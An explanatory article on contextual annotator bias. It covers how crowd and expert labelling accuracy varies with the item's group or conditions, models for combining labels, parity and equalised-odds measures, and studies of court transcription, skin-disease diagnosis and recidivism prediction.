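# Contextual annotator bias: how labelling accuracy changes with the case being labelled, and what aggregation can do about it

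## Labels, annotators and groups

Contextual annotator bias is variation in an annotator's accuracy that depends on what an item contains or on the conditions of observation. A content moderator may judge most comments well but wrongly flag harmless ones that mention a minority. A roadside camera system may find nearly every vehicle on a dry day but miss many in rain. Organisations usually collect several labels for each item and combine them into one, hoping that individual mistakes cancel out. Mistakes that depend on a feature of the item are less likely to cancel out, because many annotators may make them on the same items.

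### Why several annotators label the same item

Most machine learning systems learn from labelled examples, such as photographs with the names of the objects in them. Hiring domain experts to supply the labels would be prohibitively expensive (Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh, 2023, *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*), so developers hire crowd workers through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker is less reliable than an expert, so developers pay for several opinions on each item. ImageNet, an image collection that drove much of the progress in computer vision, contains about 14 million annotations from about 25,000 crowd workers (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024, *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*). Annotators can also be trained models or fixed decision rules, according to the same paper. A sensor system that reports "vehicle"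 or "no vehicle" is an annotator in this sense too.

The correct answers are usually missing, because anyone who had them would not need annotators. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's "true" response is unavailable. In some tasks the answer lies in the future, as when people predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In others it is doubtful that a single correct answer exists. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators and describe a growing challenge to the idea of one correct label, especially for subjective judgements such as whether a comment is toxic. Most methods for combining labels still assume one correct answer per item, which is safe when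 the task is to identify a vehicle on a road but much less so when it is to judge whether a joke is offensive.

Even labels that researchers treat as correct contain errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets. They used an algorithm to flag labels that conflicted with a model's predictions. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item or, in the largest sets, each item in a sample of those flagged. An item counted as mislabelled when fewer than three of the five workers supported the existing label, so the check was itself a vote. The estimated error rate was at least 3.3% on average and about 6% for ImageNet's validation set.

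### The basic terms

*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* summarises an experiment by Dressel and Farid that can illustrate most of the vocabulary. They recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62% of the time. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool that courts use for the same purpose, was right 65% of the time.

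An *item* is the thing to be labelled, here the description of one defendant. An *annotator* is whoever or whatever gives a label, here one participant. The *true label* is the correct answer, here whether the defendant did commit another crime. Researchers have to take that answer from official records, which are also imperfect. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) note in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that policing and arrests concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against Black citizens.

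*Context* means the features of an item, and of how it was observed, that may change how accurately annotators label it, such as rain on a camera lens. A *sensitive attribute* is the feature an analyst uses to divide items into groups for comparison, such as a defendant's race. A group's *base rate* is the share of its items whose true label is positive, where "positive" is a name for one of the two labels. If "reoffends" is the positive label, the base rates in the COMPAS data that Ceccon and colleagues use are about 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

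A *false positive* is a positive label on an item whose true label is negative, such as predicting that someone will reoffend when they don't. A *false negative* is the opposite error, such as predicting that someone won't reoffend when they do. A *confusion matrix* shows how often an annotator makes each error. The figures below are invented.

| True label | Annotator answers "will reoffend" | Annotator answers "will not reoffend" |
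|---|---|---|
| Reoffends | 0.70 (true positive rate) | 0.30 (false negative rate) |
| Does not reoffend | 0.40 (false positive rate) | 0.60 (true negative rate) |

Each row adds up to 1. The matrix holds more information than a single accuracy figure, which also depends on the mix of items. With the same matrix, this annotator is right about 64% of the time in a group with a base rate of 39% and about 65% of the time in a group with a base rate of 52%. Accuracy can therefore differ between groups even when the annotator treats them the same way.

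*Majority vote* gives each item the label that most of its annotators chose. If 12 of 20 participants answer "will reoffend", that becomes the label. A *gold task* is an item with a known true label, such as an old case whose outcome is on record, which an organisation mixes in with the other items to measure its annotators' accuracy. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) says that gold tasks should have certain answers and follow the same format and distribution as the other items, and puts the usual number at a few tens to a hundred. Both the distribution and the number matter for measuring contextual bias. Gold recordings from dry days give no information about accuracy in rain, and a hundred gold tasks spread over two item groups and two true labels leave about 25 for estimating each error rate.

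### The group of the item and the group of the annotator

Discussions of biased labels often confuse two kinds of group. The *item group* is the group the labelled item belongs to, defined for example by the defendant's race or by whether a recording contains rain. The *annotator group* is the annotator's demographic group. Comparing item groups can show whether the same annotators make more errors, or different errors, on some items than on others, while comparing annotator groups can show whether different people label the same item differently.

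The best-known dispute about COMPAS concerned the group of the item, here the defendant's race, and not the group of the annotator, since COMPAS has no race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the tool's scores for more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. *Algorithmic fairness* recounts that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to be classified as higher risk, and that white reoffenders were classified as low risk almost twice as often as Black reoffenders.

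Language researchers have studied annotator groups extensively. Xu and Jurgens report that annotators' gender, race, age and political orientation can influence their labels, particularly on socially charged tasks such as hate speech detection. Demographic attributes do not consistently explain disagreement on tasks such as judging word similarity. Xu and Jurgens also warn against predicting an individual's labels from that person's group.

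The two kinds of group can interact, in which case predicting a label requires knowing about both the text and the annotator. *Who and What?* (2026), a statistical analysis of how people rate texts, found that about 40% of the effects retained by its selection procedure combined kinds of wording with annotator characteristics. One example suggests that women may rate texts with slurs related to prostitution more severely because such slurs target women.

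From here on, contextual annotator bias means bias that varies with the item group. Annotator groups based on gender or politics don't apply to a rain sensor, but its recordings can be grouped as easily as case files, so the same formulas can cover both. Recruiting a more varied crowd changes the mix of annotator groups, but it reduces errors on a particular item group only if the new annotators make fewer of those errors or make them in the opposite direction.

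### One formal setting for race, gender and rain

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) treat these cases as one problem in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*. Each item has an unknown true label, 0 or 1, and several annotators each label it 0 or 1. The item's features influence the annotators, so their accuracy may vary from item to item. One binary feature, A, divides the items into two groups. It may stand for gender, race or, with industrial sensors, whether it is raining. An aggregation rule takes all of an item's labels and its features and returns a single label.

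The mathematics assumes that annotators err independently once the true label and the item's features are fixed. Rain that makes every sensor less accurate fits this assumption because A records it, but a puddle reflection that causes errors in all the sensors at once violates it unless the recorded features include the puddle. A two-valued feature also describes weather only coarsely, since drizzle and a downpour get the same value.

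Weather is included for a practical reason. Singer and colleagues say that industrial problems from the French railway company SNCF and the electricity grid operator RTE prompted the research. Their experiments on real data use case files and online comments, and they report no test with sensors. The extension to weather is based on the shared formulas.

### Two ways to measure a difference between item groups

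The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the two item groups in the share of items labelled positive:

|P(label = 1 | A = 1) − P(label = 1 | A = 0)|

If annotators mark as toxic 30% of the comments that mention a minority and 20% of the others, the gap is 0.10. Singer and colleagues call a set of labels ε-fair when this gap is at most a chosen tolerance ε.

The *equalised odds gap* compares error rates instead. It comes from a criterion that Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced, under which both groups must have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. With Y for the true label, the gap has two parts, one for y = 1 (true positive rates) and one for y = 0 (false positive rates):

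|P(label = 1 | Y = y, A = 1) − P(label = 1 | Y = y, A = 0)|

Analysts commonly report the larger of the two. Both parts require sorting items by their true labels, whereas the demographic parity gap needs only the given labels and the item groups. This is the main reason demographic parity dominates research on combining labels, and Singer and colleagues choose it for that reason. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) omits demographic parity because the paper is about the difficulty of measuring fairness when many true labels are unseen, which does not affect demographic parity.

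The convenience has a price, which a short calculation makes visible. The share of items labelled positive in a group equals

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate.

The demographic parity gap therefore reflects both the annotators' errors and real differences between the groups. A perfect annotator of the COMPAS cases would show a gap of about 0.13, the difference between the two base rates. The error-prone annotator in the matrix above, with the same error rates for both groups, would show a gap of only about 0.04, so it would look fairer despite being less accurate.

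Errors can also disappear from the measure. Suppose that half of the recordings contain a vehicle, both in dry weather and in rain, and that a sensor has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in dry weather. The table compares two ways rain might affect the sensor, again with invented figures.

| Effect of rain | True positive rate in rain | False positive rate in rain | Labelled positive, dry / rain | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
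|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More errors of both kinds | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0 | 0.2 |
| More missed vehicles only | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.50 / 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.2 |

The first row shows *unequal noise*, where errors are more frequent in one item group but favour neither label. The second shows *directional bias*, where errors lean towards one label more in one group than in the other. Demographic parity does not detect the unequal noise at all here because the base rate is one half. If only one recording in five contained a vehicle, the same noise would produce a demographic parity gap of 0.12.

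Singer and colleagues add an example in which an annotator treats similar items the same way and a gap between groups still appears. Suppose, for example, the second feature is whether a comment contains an insult. The annotator labels 80% of comments with an insult as toxic and 20% of those without, whichever group the comment mentions. If three quarters of the comments mentioning one group contain an insult, and one quarter of those mentioning the other do, the annotator labels 65% of the first set and 35% of the second as toxic, a gap of 30 percentage points.

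Hardt and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Dwork and others, raise two objections to demographic parity as a standard of fairness. Demographic parity permits careful decisions in one group and careless ones in the other, as long as both groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. It also rules out perfectly correct labels whenever base rates differ. Both objections also apply to annotators. A low demographic parity gap shows that two groups receive positive labels at similar rates, which is sometimes the aim, but it is weak evidence that the labels are equally accurate.

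### How the errors cause harm

Wrong labels in training data can make a model less accurate for one group than for another. Ceccon and colleagues changed 20% of female patients' positive disease labels to negative in the training and validation data for a chest X-ray model. On unaltered test data, the model's gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 0.01 to 0.09. It reached 0.40 when they changed 80% of the positive labels instead of 20%. Making the same 20% change for Black defendants in the COMPAS data moved the gap only from 0.17 to 0.21, which was within the range of chance. Ceccon and colleagues attribute such differences to how easily a model can infer the group from other features. Sex was almost perfectly predictable from the X-rays, while race was only moderately predictable from the COMPAS data.

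Labels from real crowds also make worse training data than the true labels. Lazier and colleagues trained models on combined crowd labels for defendants and for online comments. These models were between 2.5 and 7.6 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the true labels, and they were less fair. The comparison includes every kind of labelling error, so it does not show how much of the loss is due to item groups.

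The same errors in test data can hide the damage. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) used photographs of faces in which each label outlines a region. They shrank the outlines in a chosen share of the women's images and left the men's intact. When that share rose from 50% to 75%, the gap between men and women measured against the altered labels fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points, so a developer with only those labels would have concluded that the model was becoming fairer. Measured against the original outlines, the gap grew from 5.5 to 17.0 points.

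Labels affect people through the decisions based on them. Parikh and colleagues describe how a model that systematically draws tumours too large for some patients can lead to errors in surgery or radiotherapy planning. Defendants with a high risk score can lose the chance of a lighter sentence or early release. In content moderation, a platform can remove a comment based directly on the annotators' vote, without using a model.

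## How accuracy is written as a function of context

A model of labelling errors gives the probability that an annotator will choose each label, and models differ in what that probability can depend on. In the simplest models, it depends only on the annotator. Later models add the true label, the item's difficulty and eventually any recorded feature of the item, including its group. Each addition can capture differences that a simpler model averages away, but it also adds parameters to estimate.

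### From one accuracy to a confusion matrix

Muhammadi, Rabiee and Hosseini (2013), in *Crowd Labeling*, arrange the common models as one family. In the simplest member every annotator has the same accuracy, which is the assumption behind majority vote. The next gives each annotator r a separate accuracy:

P(label_r = y | Y = y) = α_r, for both y = 0 and y = 1

If a model gives each annotator a single accuracy, a value of 1 describes an expert, 0.5 describes someone who guesses at random, and anything lower describes someone who is wrong more often than right. A few labels per annotator are enough to estimate this number. But Muhammadi and colleagues warn that the model fails when an annotator's expertise varies a lot between categories of item. It also treats false positives and false negatives as equally likely, so it cannot describe a moderator who catches every toxic comment but flags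 a third of the harmless ones.

The model that Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979 replaces the single number with a confusion matrix for each annotator:

π_r(k, l) = P(label_r = l | Y = k)

With K possible labels, each matrix has K(K − 1) free parameters, or two for binary labels and 90 for ten categories. The same model also suits diagnostic tests, with the tests as raters and the patients as items, according to the documentation of Stan, a statistical modelling language.

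For binary labels, Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, describe the two free numbers as the biases of two coins:

sensitivity_r = P(label_r = 1 | Y = 1)
specificity_r = P(label_r = 0 | Y = 0)

The two-coin model gives each annotator a sensitivity, which is the true positive rate, and a specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. If the true label is 1, the annotator tosses a coin whose probability of heads is the sensitivity, and reports the true label on heads. If the true label is 0, the annotator does the same with a second coin, whose probability of heads is the specificity. In the one-coin model, the two probabilities are equal.

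Neither coin depends on the item. Raykar and colleagues, who worked on medical scans, acknowledge that this assumes a radiologist performs equally well across all sub-groups of the data. They add in a footnote that this is not entirely true, because some radiologists are particularly good at detecting certain kinds of lesion. In another footnote, they admit that annotators do not err independently, since nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer.

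Annotators' errors look correlated when a model leaves out context that affects their accuracy. Suppose that five annotators each mislabel 20% of the items in one group and 40% in another group of the same size, and that they err independently within each group. A model that uses only their average error rate of 30% predicts that all five will be wrong on 0.24% of items, but the true figure is 0.53%.

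Raykar and colleagues use the items' features only to predict how likely the true label is to be 1, and keep sensitivity and specificity fixed. *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* describes later work by Rodrigues and others that uses a more flexible predictor but also keeps them fixed. A model can therefore rely heavily on context to predict the true label and still assume that annotators' accuracy does not depend on it.

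### Difficult items and different skills

Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, let accuracy depend on the item through its difficulty. Their model, GLAD, gives each annotator an ability α_r and each item i a positive number β_i, whose inverse is the difficulty:

P(label_r = Y | item i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_r β_i))

As difficulty rises, every annotator's accuracy moves towards 0.5. Suppose β is 1 for dry recordings and 0.5 for recordings in rain. The accuracy of a sensor system with ability 2 then drops from 88% in dry weather to 73% in rain, and that of a system with ability 1 drops from 73% to 62%. GLAD can therefore represent cases where rain makes vehicles harder for every system to detect.

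In a simulation by Whitehill and colleagues, methods that ignored difficulty mislabelled more images than GLAD, which models it. Fifty artificial annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Every annotator was right on all the easy images, but on the hard ones good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4% and majority vote 11.2%. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but the results make sense only with the ratio reversed, since a majority vote that included 48 annotators with 95% accuracy would almost never be wrong.) A bad annotator's accuracy averages 77% across all the images, which greatly overstates the value of that annotator's vote on the hard ones.

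GLAD has two limits that matter for contextual bias. It assumes that an annotator who is more accurate than another on one item is more accurate on every item, so it cannot describe two sensors when one is better in dry weather and the other in rain. It also assumes that an annotator's accuracy is the same for both true labels, so it cannot describe annotators who lean towards one answer. *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations in which GLAD did worse than majority vote when annotators differed strongly in how they leaned.

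Their own model removes both limits. Each image is a point x_i with several coordinates, and each annotator has a weight for every coordinate, collected in w_r, and a threshold τ_r:

P(label_r = 1 | x_i) = Φ(w_r · x_i − τ_r)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. In the paper's example, annotators pick out images of ducks. One coordinate represents what distinguishes ducks from geese, and another represents what distinguishes them from grebes. An annotator may be alert to one distinction but not the other. The paper's diagram includes weather among the factors that shape an image and therefore its coordinates.

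This formula can also express a bias specific to one group of items. If a coordinate equals 1 for comments that mention a minority and 0 for all others, an annotator with a positive weight on it has a lower threshold for those comments alone. However, Welinder and colleagues infer the coordinates from the labels, so the coordinates are unnamed and hard to interpret. An analyst who finds one that divides the annotators still has to work out whether it represents race, rain or something that nobody recorded.

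### Accuracy as a function of recorded features

Yan, Rosales and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling annotator expertise*, let accuracy depend on features that are on record. An extended version, *Learning from multiple annotators with varying expertise* (2013), gives the formula

P(label_r = Y | X = x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w_r · x + γ_r)))

where w_r holds one weight per feature and γ_r sets the accuracy when all features are zero. The paper's example is a radiologist reading blurry images. Suppose that two radiologists are both right 90% of the time on sharp images (γ = 2.2) and that blur is a number from 0 to 1. If the weight on blur is −1.5 for the first and −0.3 for the second, their accuracy on the blurriest images is 67% and 87%. Unlike GLAD, this model lets the same condition affect annotators differently.

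It still gives both true labels the same accuracy. An analyst can remove this restriction by fitting separate functions for Y = 1 and Y = 0, which doubles the number of parameters. It also adds up the effects of features on a fixed scale, so it needs an extra term to describe a camera system that works in rain and in darkness but fails when it is both rainy and dark.

If the only feature of interest is the item group, a simpler option is one confusion matrix per annotator and group, as Goel and Faltings (2019) propose in *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints*:

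A_{r,a}(y, l) = P(label_r = l | Y = y, A = a)

An annotator is defined as unbiased when the two matrices are identical. The model can represent, separately for each annotator, more errors in one group, a lean towards one label in one group, or both. But it treats all items in a group with the same true label as equally hard.

The analysis by Singer and colleagues starts from a more general expression:

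p_r(a, x) = P(label_r = y | Y = y, X = x, A = a)

Here x stands for the recorded features other than the group. Accuracy may take any value at each combination of group and features. Models that give each annotator a single accuracy are special cases, as is Yan and colleagues' logistic model. GLAD is a special case only if the recorded features determine an item's difficulty.

p_r(a, x) has the same value for y = 0 and y = 1, so among items that share the same a and x, an annotator can be inaccurate but cannot lean towards either label. An appendix removes this restriction by using a full confusion matrix for every a and x. In their experiments, Singer and colleagues drop the dependence on x and keep one matrix per annotator and group. They leave annotators whose accuracy depends on further features to future work, partly because the labels alone may not determine so many unknowns.

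In *crowd-hpo*, a comparison of methods for learning from crowd labels, Herde, Lührs and colleagues (2025) report that many current methods still use confusion matrices, while more complex ones train a neural network to predict accuracy from the item and the annotator. The network can apply what it learns about one item to others it treats as similar. This helps when annotators make similar errors on those items, and misleads when they don't.

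### Counting the parameters

The table shows how many unknowns there are for a data set the same size as one of Singer and colleagues' synthetic data sets, with R = 100 annotators, N = 2,000 items and five labels per item (10,000 labels). The counts assume two item groups and d = 5 additional yes/no features that the synthetic data did not have. They leave out the base rates, which a model also has to estimate.

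| What the model lets vary | Parameters | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by annotator | R | 100 |
| Accuracy by annotator and true label | 2R | 200 |
| Accuracy by annotator, true label and item group | 4R | 400 |
| Accuracy by annotator, as a logistic function of group and features | R(d + 2) | 700 |
| Annotator ability and item difficulty | R + N | 2,100 |
| Skills and item coordinates in two dimensions | 3R + 2N | 4,300 |
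| Accuracy by annotator at every combination of group and features | 2^(d+1) R | 6,400 |
| The same, also by true label | 2^(d+2) R | 12,800 |

The last model has more unknowns than there are labels. One more yes/no feature would double its number of unknowns but add only 100 to the logistic model. The shortage of labels is worse for individual annotators. Each participant in Dressel and Farid's experiment gave 50 labels. With one matrix per group, that is an average of 12 or 13 labels for each of four error rates. With a matrix for every combination in the last row, each participant would have 128 error rates, most of them with no labels.

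### Unequal noise and directional bias

Even the simple model with one matrix per group can represent both unequal noise and directional bias. In the two cases below, half the items in each group are truly positive.

| Case | Item group | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy | Labelled positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal noise | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Unequal noise | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
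| Directional bias | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Directional bias | 1 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.65 |

With unequal noise, accuracy differs by 0.20 between the groups, but the demographic parity gap is zero because the extra false positives in group 1 exactly replace the true positives the annotator misses. With directional bias, accuracy is the same in both groups and the parity gap is 0.15. An auditor will therefore overlook unequal noise by comparing only the shares of positive labels, and directional bias by comparing only accuracy. The equalised odds gap shows both problems, at 0.20 for unequal noise and 0.15 for directional bias.

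The reason lies in how the two error rates move. Write ΔTPR and ΔFPR for the differences between the groups in true and false positive rates, and b for a base rate that both groups share. Then

parity gap = |b ΔTPR + (1 − b) ΔFPR|
accuracy gap = |b ΔTPR − (1 − b) ΔFPR|

Unequal noise moves the two rates in opposite directions, so at b = 0.5 the changes cancel in the parity gap. Directional bias moves them in the same direction, so the changes cancel in the accuracy gap instead. Many real annotators will show a mixture of the two. For example, the earlier sensor that only missed more vehicles in rain has a parity gap and an accuracy gap of 0.10 each.

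The separation is this clean only at a base rate of one half. If one item in five is positive in both groups, unequal noise produces a parity gap, as it did for the sensor in rain. The directional bias in the table then produces an accuracy gap of 0.09, because most items are negative and so false positives count for more. Content moderation usually has a low base rate, since hateful posts are a small fraction of what people write, as Singer and colleagues note. A parity gap there may come from inaccuracy alone, without any lean towards one label.

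### Discrimination and threshold

Psychologists draw a similar distinction in signal detection theory. An annotator receives a signal from each item, such as an impression of how toxic a comment is, and gives a positive label when the signal exceeds a threshold. Signals from positive items are stronger on average, but the two distributions overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of the signals' spread. The threshold, written λ, is measured from the midpoint between them. Welinder and colleagues give formulas for both in terms of the true positive rate h and the false positive rate f:

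d′ = Φ⁻¹(h) − Φ⁻¹(f)
λ = −½ (Φ⁻¹(h) + Φ⁻¹(f))

In the unequal noise case, d′ falls from 1.68 in group 0 to 0.51 in group 1, and λ is zero in both. The annotator finds it much harder to tell positive from negative items in group 1 but favours neither label.

In the directional case, the threshold drops from 0 to −0.63, so the annotator accepts more false positives to avoid false negatives. But d′ also rises, from 1.68 to 2.03. The annotator distinguishes the items in group 1 better, but the low threshold cancels the gain in accuracy. With a neutral threshold, accuracy in that group would be about 84.5% instead of 80%. If d′ had stayed at 1.68 and only the threshold had moved, a false positive rate of 0.35 would have come with a true positive rate of about 0.90 and an accuracy of about 78%. Two groups with equal accuracy can therefore differ in discrimination as well as in threshold.

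These figures depend on the assumption that both distributions are normal with equal spread. The formulas also fail when an observed error rate is zero, which can easily happen when there are only a few gold tasks.

Models that allow only thresholds to differ capture only part of the problem. In earlier work by Valera, Singla and Rodriguez, judges know each defendant's true risk and apply different thresholds to Black and white defendants. Goel and Faltings object that thresholds alone cannot capture unequal error rates. In signal detection terms, moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so it cannot make both kinds more frequent for one group.

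### When matching items get the same treatment

As the example of comments with insults showed, a gap between groups does not prove that the group itself affected the annotator. Singer and colleagues make this precise with a local measure. Let Q_a(x) = P(label = 1 | X = x, A = a) be the share of positive labels among items of group a with features x. The local disparity is

U(x) = |Q_1(x) − Q_0(x)|

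Their Lemma 2.2 states that an annotator with U(x) = 0 for every x can still show a demographic parity gap, because each group's share of positive labels is an average of Q_a(x) weighted by how common each x is in that group.

Suppose rain does not affect a roadside sensor, and half of the recordings in every condition contain a vehicle. The sensor's false positive rate is always 0.1, but its true positive rate is 0.9 by day and 0.5 at night.

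| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled positive, wet or dry | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy, wet or dry | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Share of the dry recordings | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Share of the rainy recordings | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Because it happens to rain mostly at night, the sensor labels 46% of the dry recordings as positive and 36% of the rainy ones, a parity gap of 0.10. Its accuracy is 86% in dry weather and 76% in rain. An engineer who fitted one confusion matrix per weather group would find that the true positive rate falls from 0.82 to 0.62 in rain, and might install wipers when the problem is darkness and the sensor needs lamps. The parity gap can also be zero when rain does affect the sensor, for example if it reports too many vehicles in rain by day and too few in rain at night.

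A local disparity of zero does not guarantee equal accuracy either, because U(x) compares labels, not errors. If positive items are more common in one group even among items with the same recorded features, a perfect annotator has a local disparity above zero, so an annotator whose local disparity is zero must be making mistakes.

The lemma is also relevant to hiding a sensitive attribute from annotators. People who see only a defendant's file, and not the defendant's race, cannot treat two identical files differently. Goel and Faltings recount that in Dressel and Farid's experiment, hiding race from participants hardly changed the racial difference in error rates. The files themselves differed between the groups, so whether the remaining gap counts as bias depends on whether the features in the file are a fair basis for the judgement. That is doubtful for arrest records, because they reflect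 uneven policing.

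## Human annotators: accuracy by the race, dialect, skin tone or gender in the item

Measuring how people's accuracy varies between groups of items requires true labels, which the main studies get from very different sources. In studies that play recorded sentences, the researchers know what the speaker said. Studies that show doctors photographs of rashes rely on specialists to confirm the diagnosis. Studies of reoffending use arrest records, and a study of smiles uses a computer program that detects muscle movements. There is no accepted true label for how offensive a tweet is.

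### Speech and skin: lower accuracy in one group

Court reporters transcribe what witnesses say, and in the United States they must pass a test at 95% or 98% accuracy to become certified. For *Testifying While Black* (2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues gave certified reporters in Philadelphia everyday sentences in African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, with its own grammar and pronunciation. Each reporter transcribed 83 sentences, according to the news site Defender Network. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Study shows court reporters transcribe testimony by African Americans incorrectly* (2019) gives 2,241 transcriptions in total, which implies 27 reporters, and an accuracy of 82.9%. In 31% of the transcriptions, the errors changed the content of what the speaker said.

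Jones and colleagues attribute the errors to the dialect's grammar, its sounds and the separate accents that have developed in a racially segregated city. Lack of exposure could explain the difficulty with all three. Some errors changed the record of who had done what. Because a transcript has no positive or negative label, these figures can't show a bias towards one answer. They are consistent with unequal noise, although a single error can still help or harm one side in a trial.

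The 12-point gap between 82.9% and the 95% standard does not isolate the effect of dialect, because the certification test uses different material and conditions. *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English* (Walker, 2026) directly compares transcription of Black English and Standard American English by private services, which US courts and lawyers regularly rely on. Both human and AI transcription contained more mistakes in Black English, and the mistakes often changed or obscured the meaning in legally relevant ways.

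The certification test works like a set of gold tasks, but it contains no items from the group where accuracy is low. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports that the Philadelphia study's researchers oppose bringing in translators and argue that certification should test accuracy in the dialect.

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked doctors in 39 countries to diagnose skin diseases from single photographs (*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*). The 364 images covered 46 diseases and were spread almost evenly over skin tones. Three dermatologists helped check the reference diagnoses. The main analysis includes 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care physicians, who could give up to three diagnoses for each of ten images.

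| Doctors | First diagnosis correct | Drop on dark skin | Any of three correct | Drop on dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 5 points | 38% | 3 points (within the range of chance) |
| Primary-care physicians | 14% | 3 points | 19% | 4 points |

The average combines diseases with very different gaps. Dermatologists' first diagnoses were less accurate on dark skin by 20 percentage points for Lyme disease, 19 for pityriasis rosea (a rash) and 18 for atopic dermatitis (the most common form of eczema). Three dermatologists had chosen the eight main diseases partly because they expected accuracy to differ by skin tone, so a random sample of skin complaints might show a smaller gap.

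With 46 possible diseases, "positive" has no single meaning, but the doctors also said whether they would order a biopsy, which is a yes-or-no decision. Dermatologists would order one less often on dark skin than on light skin for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a potentially fatal cancer, and more often for atopic dermatitis and pityriasis rosea, which are not life-threatening. They were therefore worse at separating dangerous cases from harmless ones on dark skin, which is unequal noise rather than just a general tendency to order more or fewer biopsies.

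Lack of exposure is again a plausible cause. Primary-care physicians who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. But dermatologists' accuracy showed no clear link with the patients they saw, and some of the difficulty may lie in the images. The rash of Lyme disease typically forms a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin, but may look brown, black or purple on darker skin. A doctor who has learned to look for redness then has fewer visual cues, and can't improve the lighting or question the patient when working from a single photograph. Mislabelled images are an unlikely explanation, because Groh and colleagues found similar error rates across image sources.

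Later research has not established why accuracy differs by skin tone. *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones* (Ding, Chin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies, including the one by Groh and colleagues. Accuracy was lower on darker skin in 11 of them, higher in three and not significantly different in two. (The review is inconsistent about one of the three, a study of lupus.) Some diseases are easier to recognise on darker skin, such as tinea versicolor, a fungal infection that changes the skin's colour, perhaps because the colour change is greater. This held for both doctors and students. The assessors' own skin type made no significant difference, so accuracy here depends on the patient's skin tone but apparently not on the annotator's.

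Ding and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as very low. Only three of the studies measured misdiagnosis in real clinics, and none took place where most patients have darker skin. Doctors in such a place would have seen many patients with dark skin, so a study there could help show whether errors come from lack of exposure or from conditions being harder to diagnose on darker skin. One result favours lack of exposure as the explanation. Medical students tested in 2025, after their course had added many more images of darker skin, did significantly better on darker skin than on light.

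Diagnostic suggestions that are equally accurate for light and dark skin can still widen the gap in doctors' accuracy between the two. Groh and colleagues showed the doctors suggestions from a model with similar accuracy on all skin tones. Primary-care physicians' first diagnoses on the eight main diseases improved from 13% to 22% correct, but the gap between light and dark skin grew by 5 percentage points. They suggest that these physicians may not know which of the suggested diseases they can rule out on dark skin.

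### Reoffending: equal accuracy, different errors

Dressel and Farid's experiment on predicting reoffending produced a different pattern. They drew 1,000 defendants from the Broward County data and had 20 people judge each one, for a total of 20,000 labels. The descriptions listed the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right. Researchers who study how to combine labels now reuse these answers under the name Crowd Judgment.

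Dressel and Farid reported error rates for the combined votes. In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues recalculated those rates for individual answers and repeated the experiment with new participants.

| Experiment and defendants | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, Black | 62.2% | 46.7% | 31.1% |
| Original, white | 63.2% | 31.1% | 42.7% |
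| Repeat, Black | 62.2% | 45.3% | 32.2% |
| Repeat, white | 61.6% | 36.1% | 42.3% |

(The false positive rate of 31.1% for white defendants may be a slip. With the base rate of 37% that Mallari and colleagues give, the other two figures in that row imply about 33%.)

Accuracy is almost the same for both groups, but the errors differ in direction. Participants wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants and missed it more often for white defendants. In the repeat, signal detection analysis gives a discrimination (d′) of 0.58 for Black defendants and 0.55 for white ones, so participants could tell reoffenders from others about equally well in both groups. The threshold for predicting reoffending is lower for Black defendants (−0.17) than for white ones (0.08), so the bias is directional, with hardly any unequal noise.

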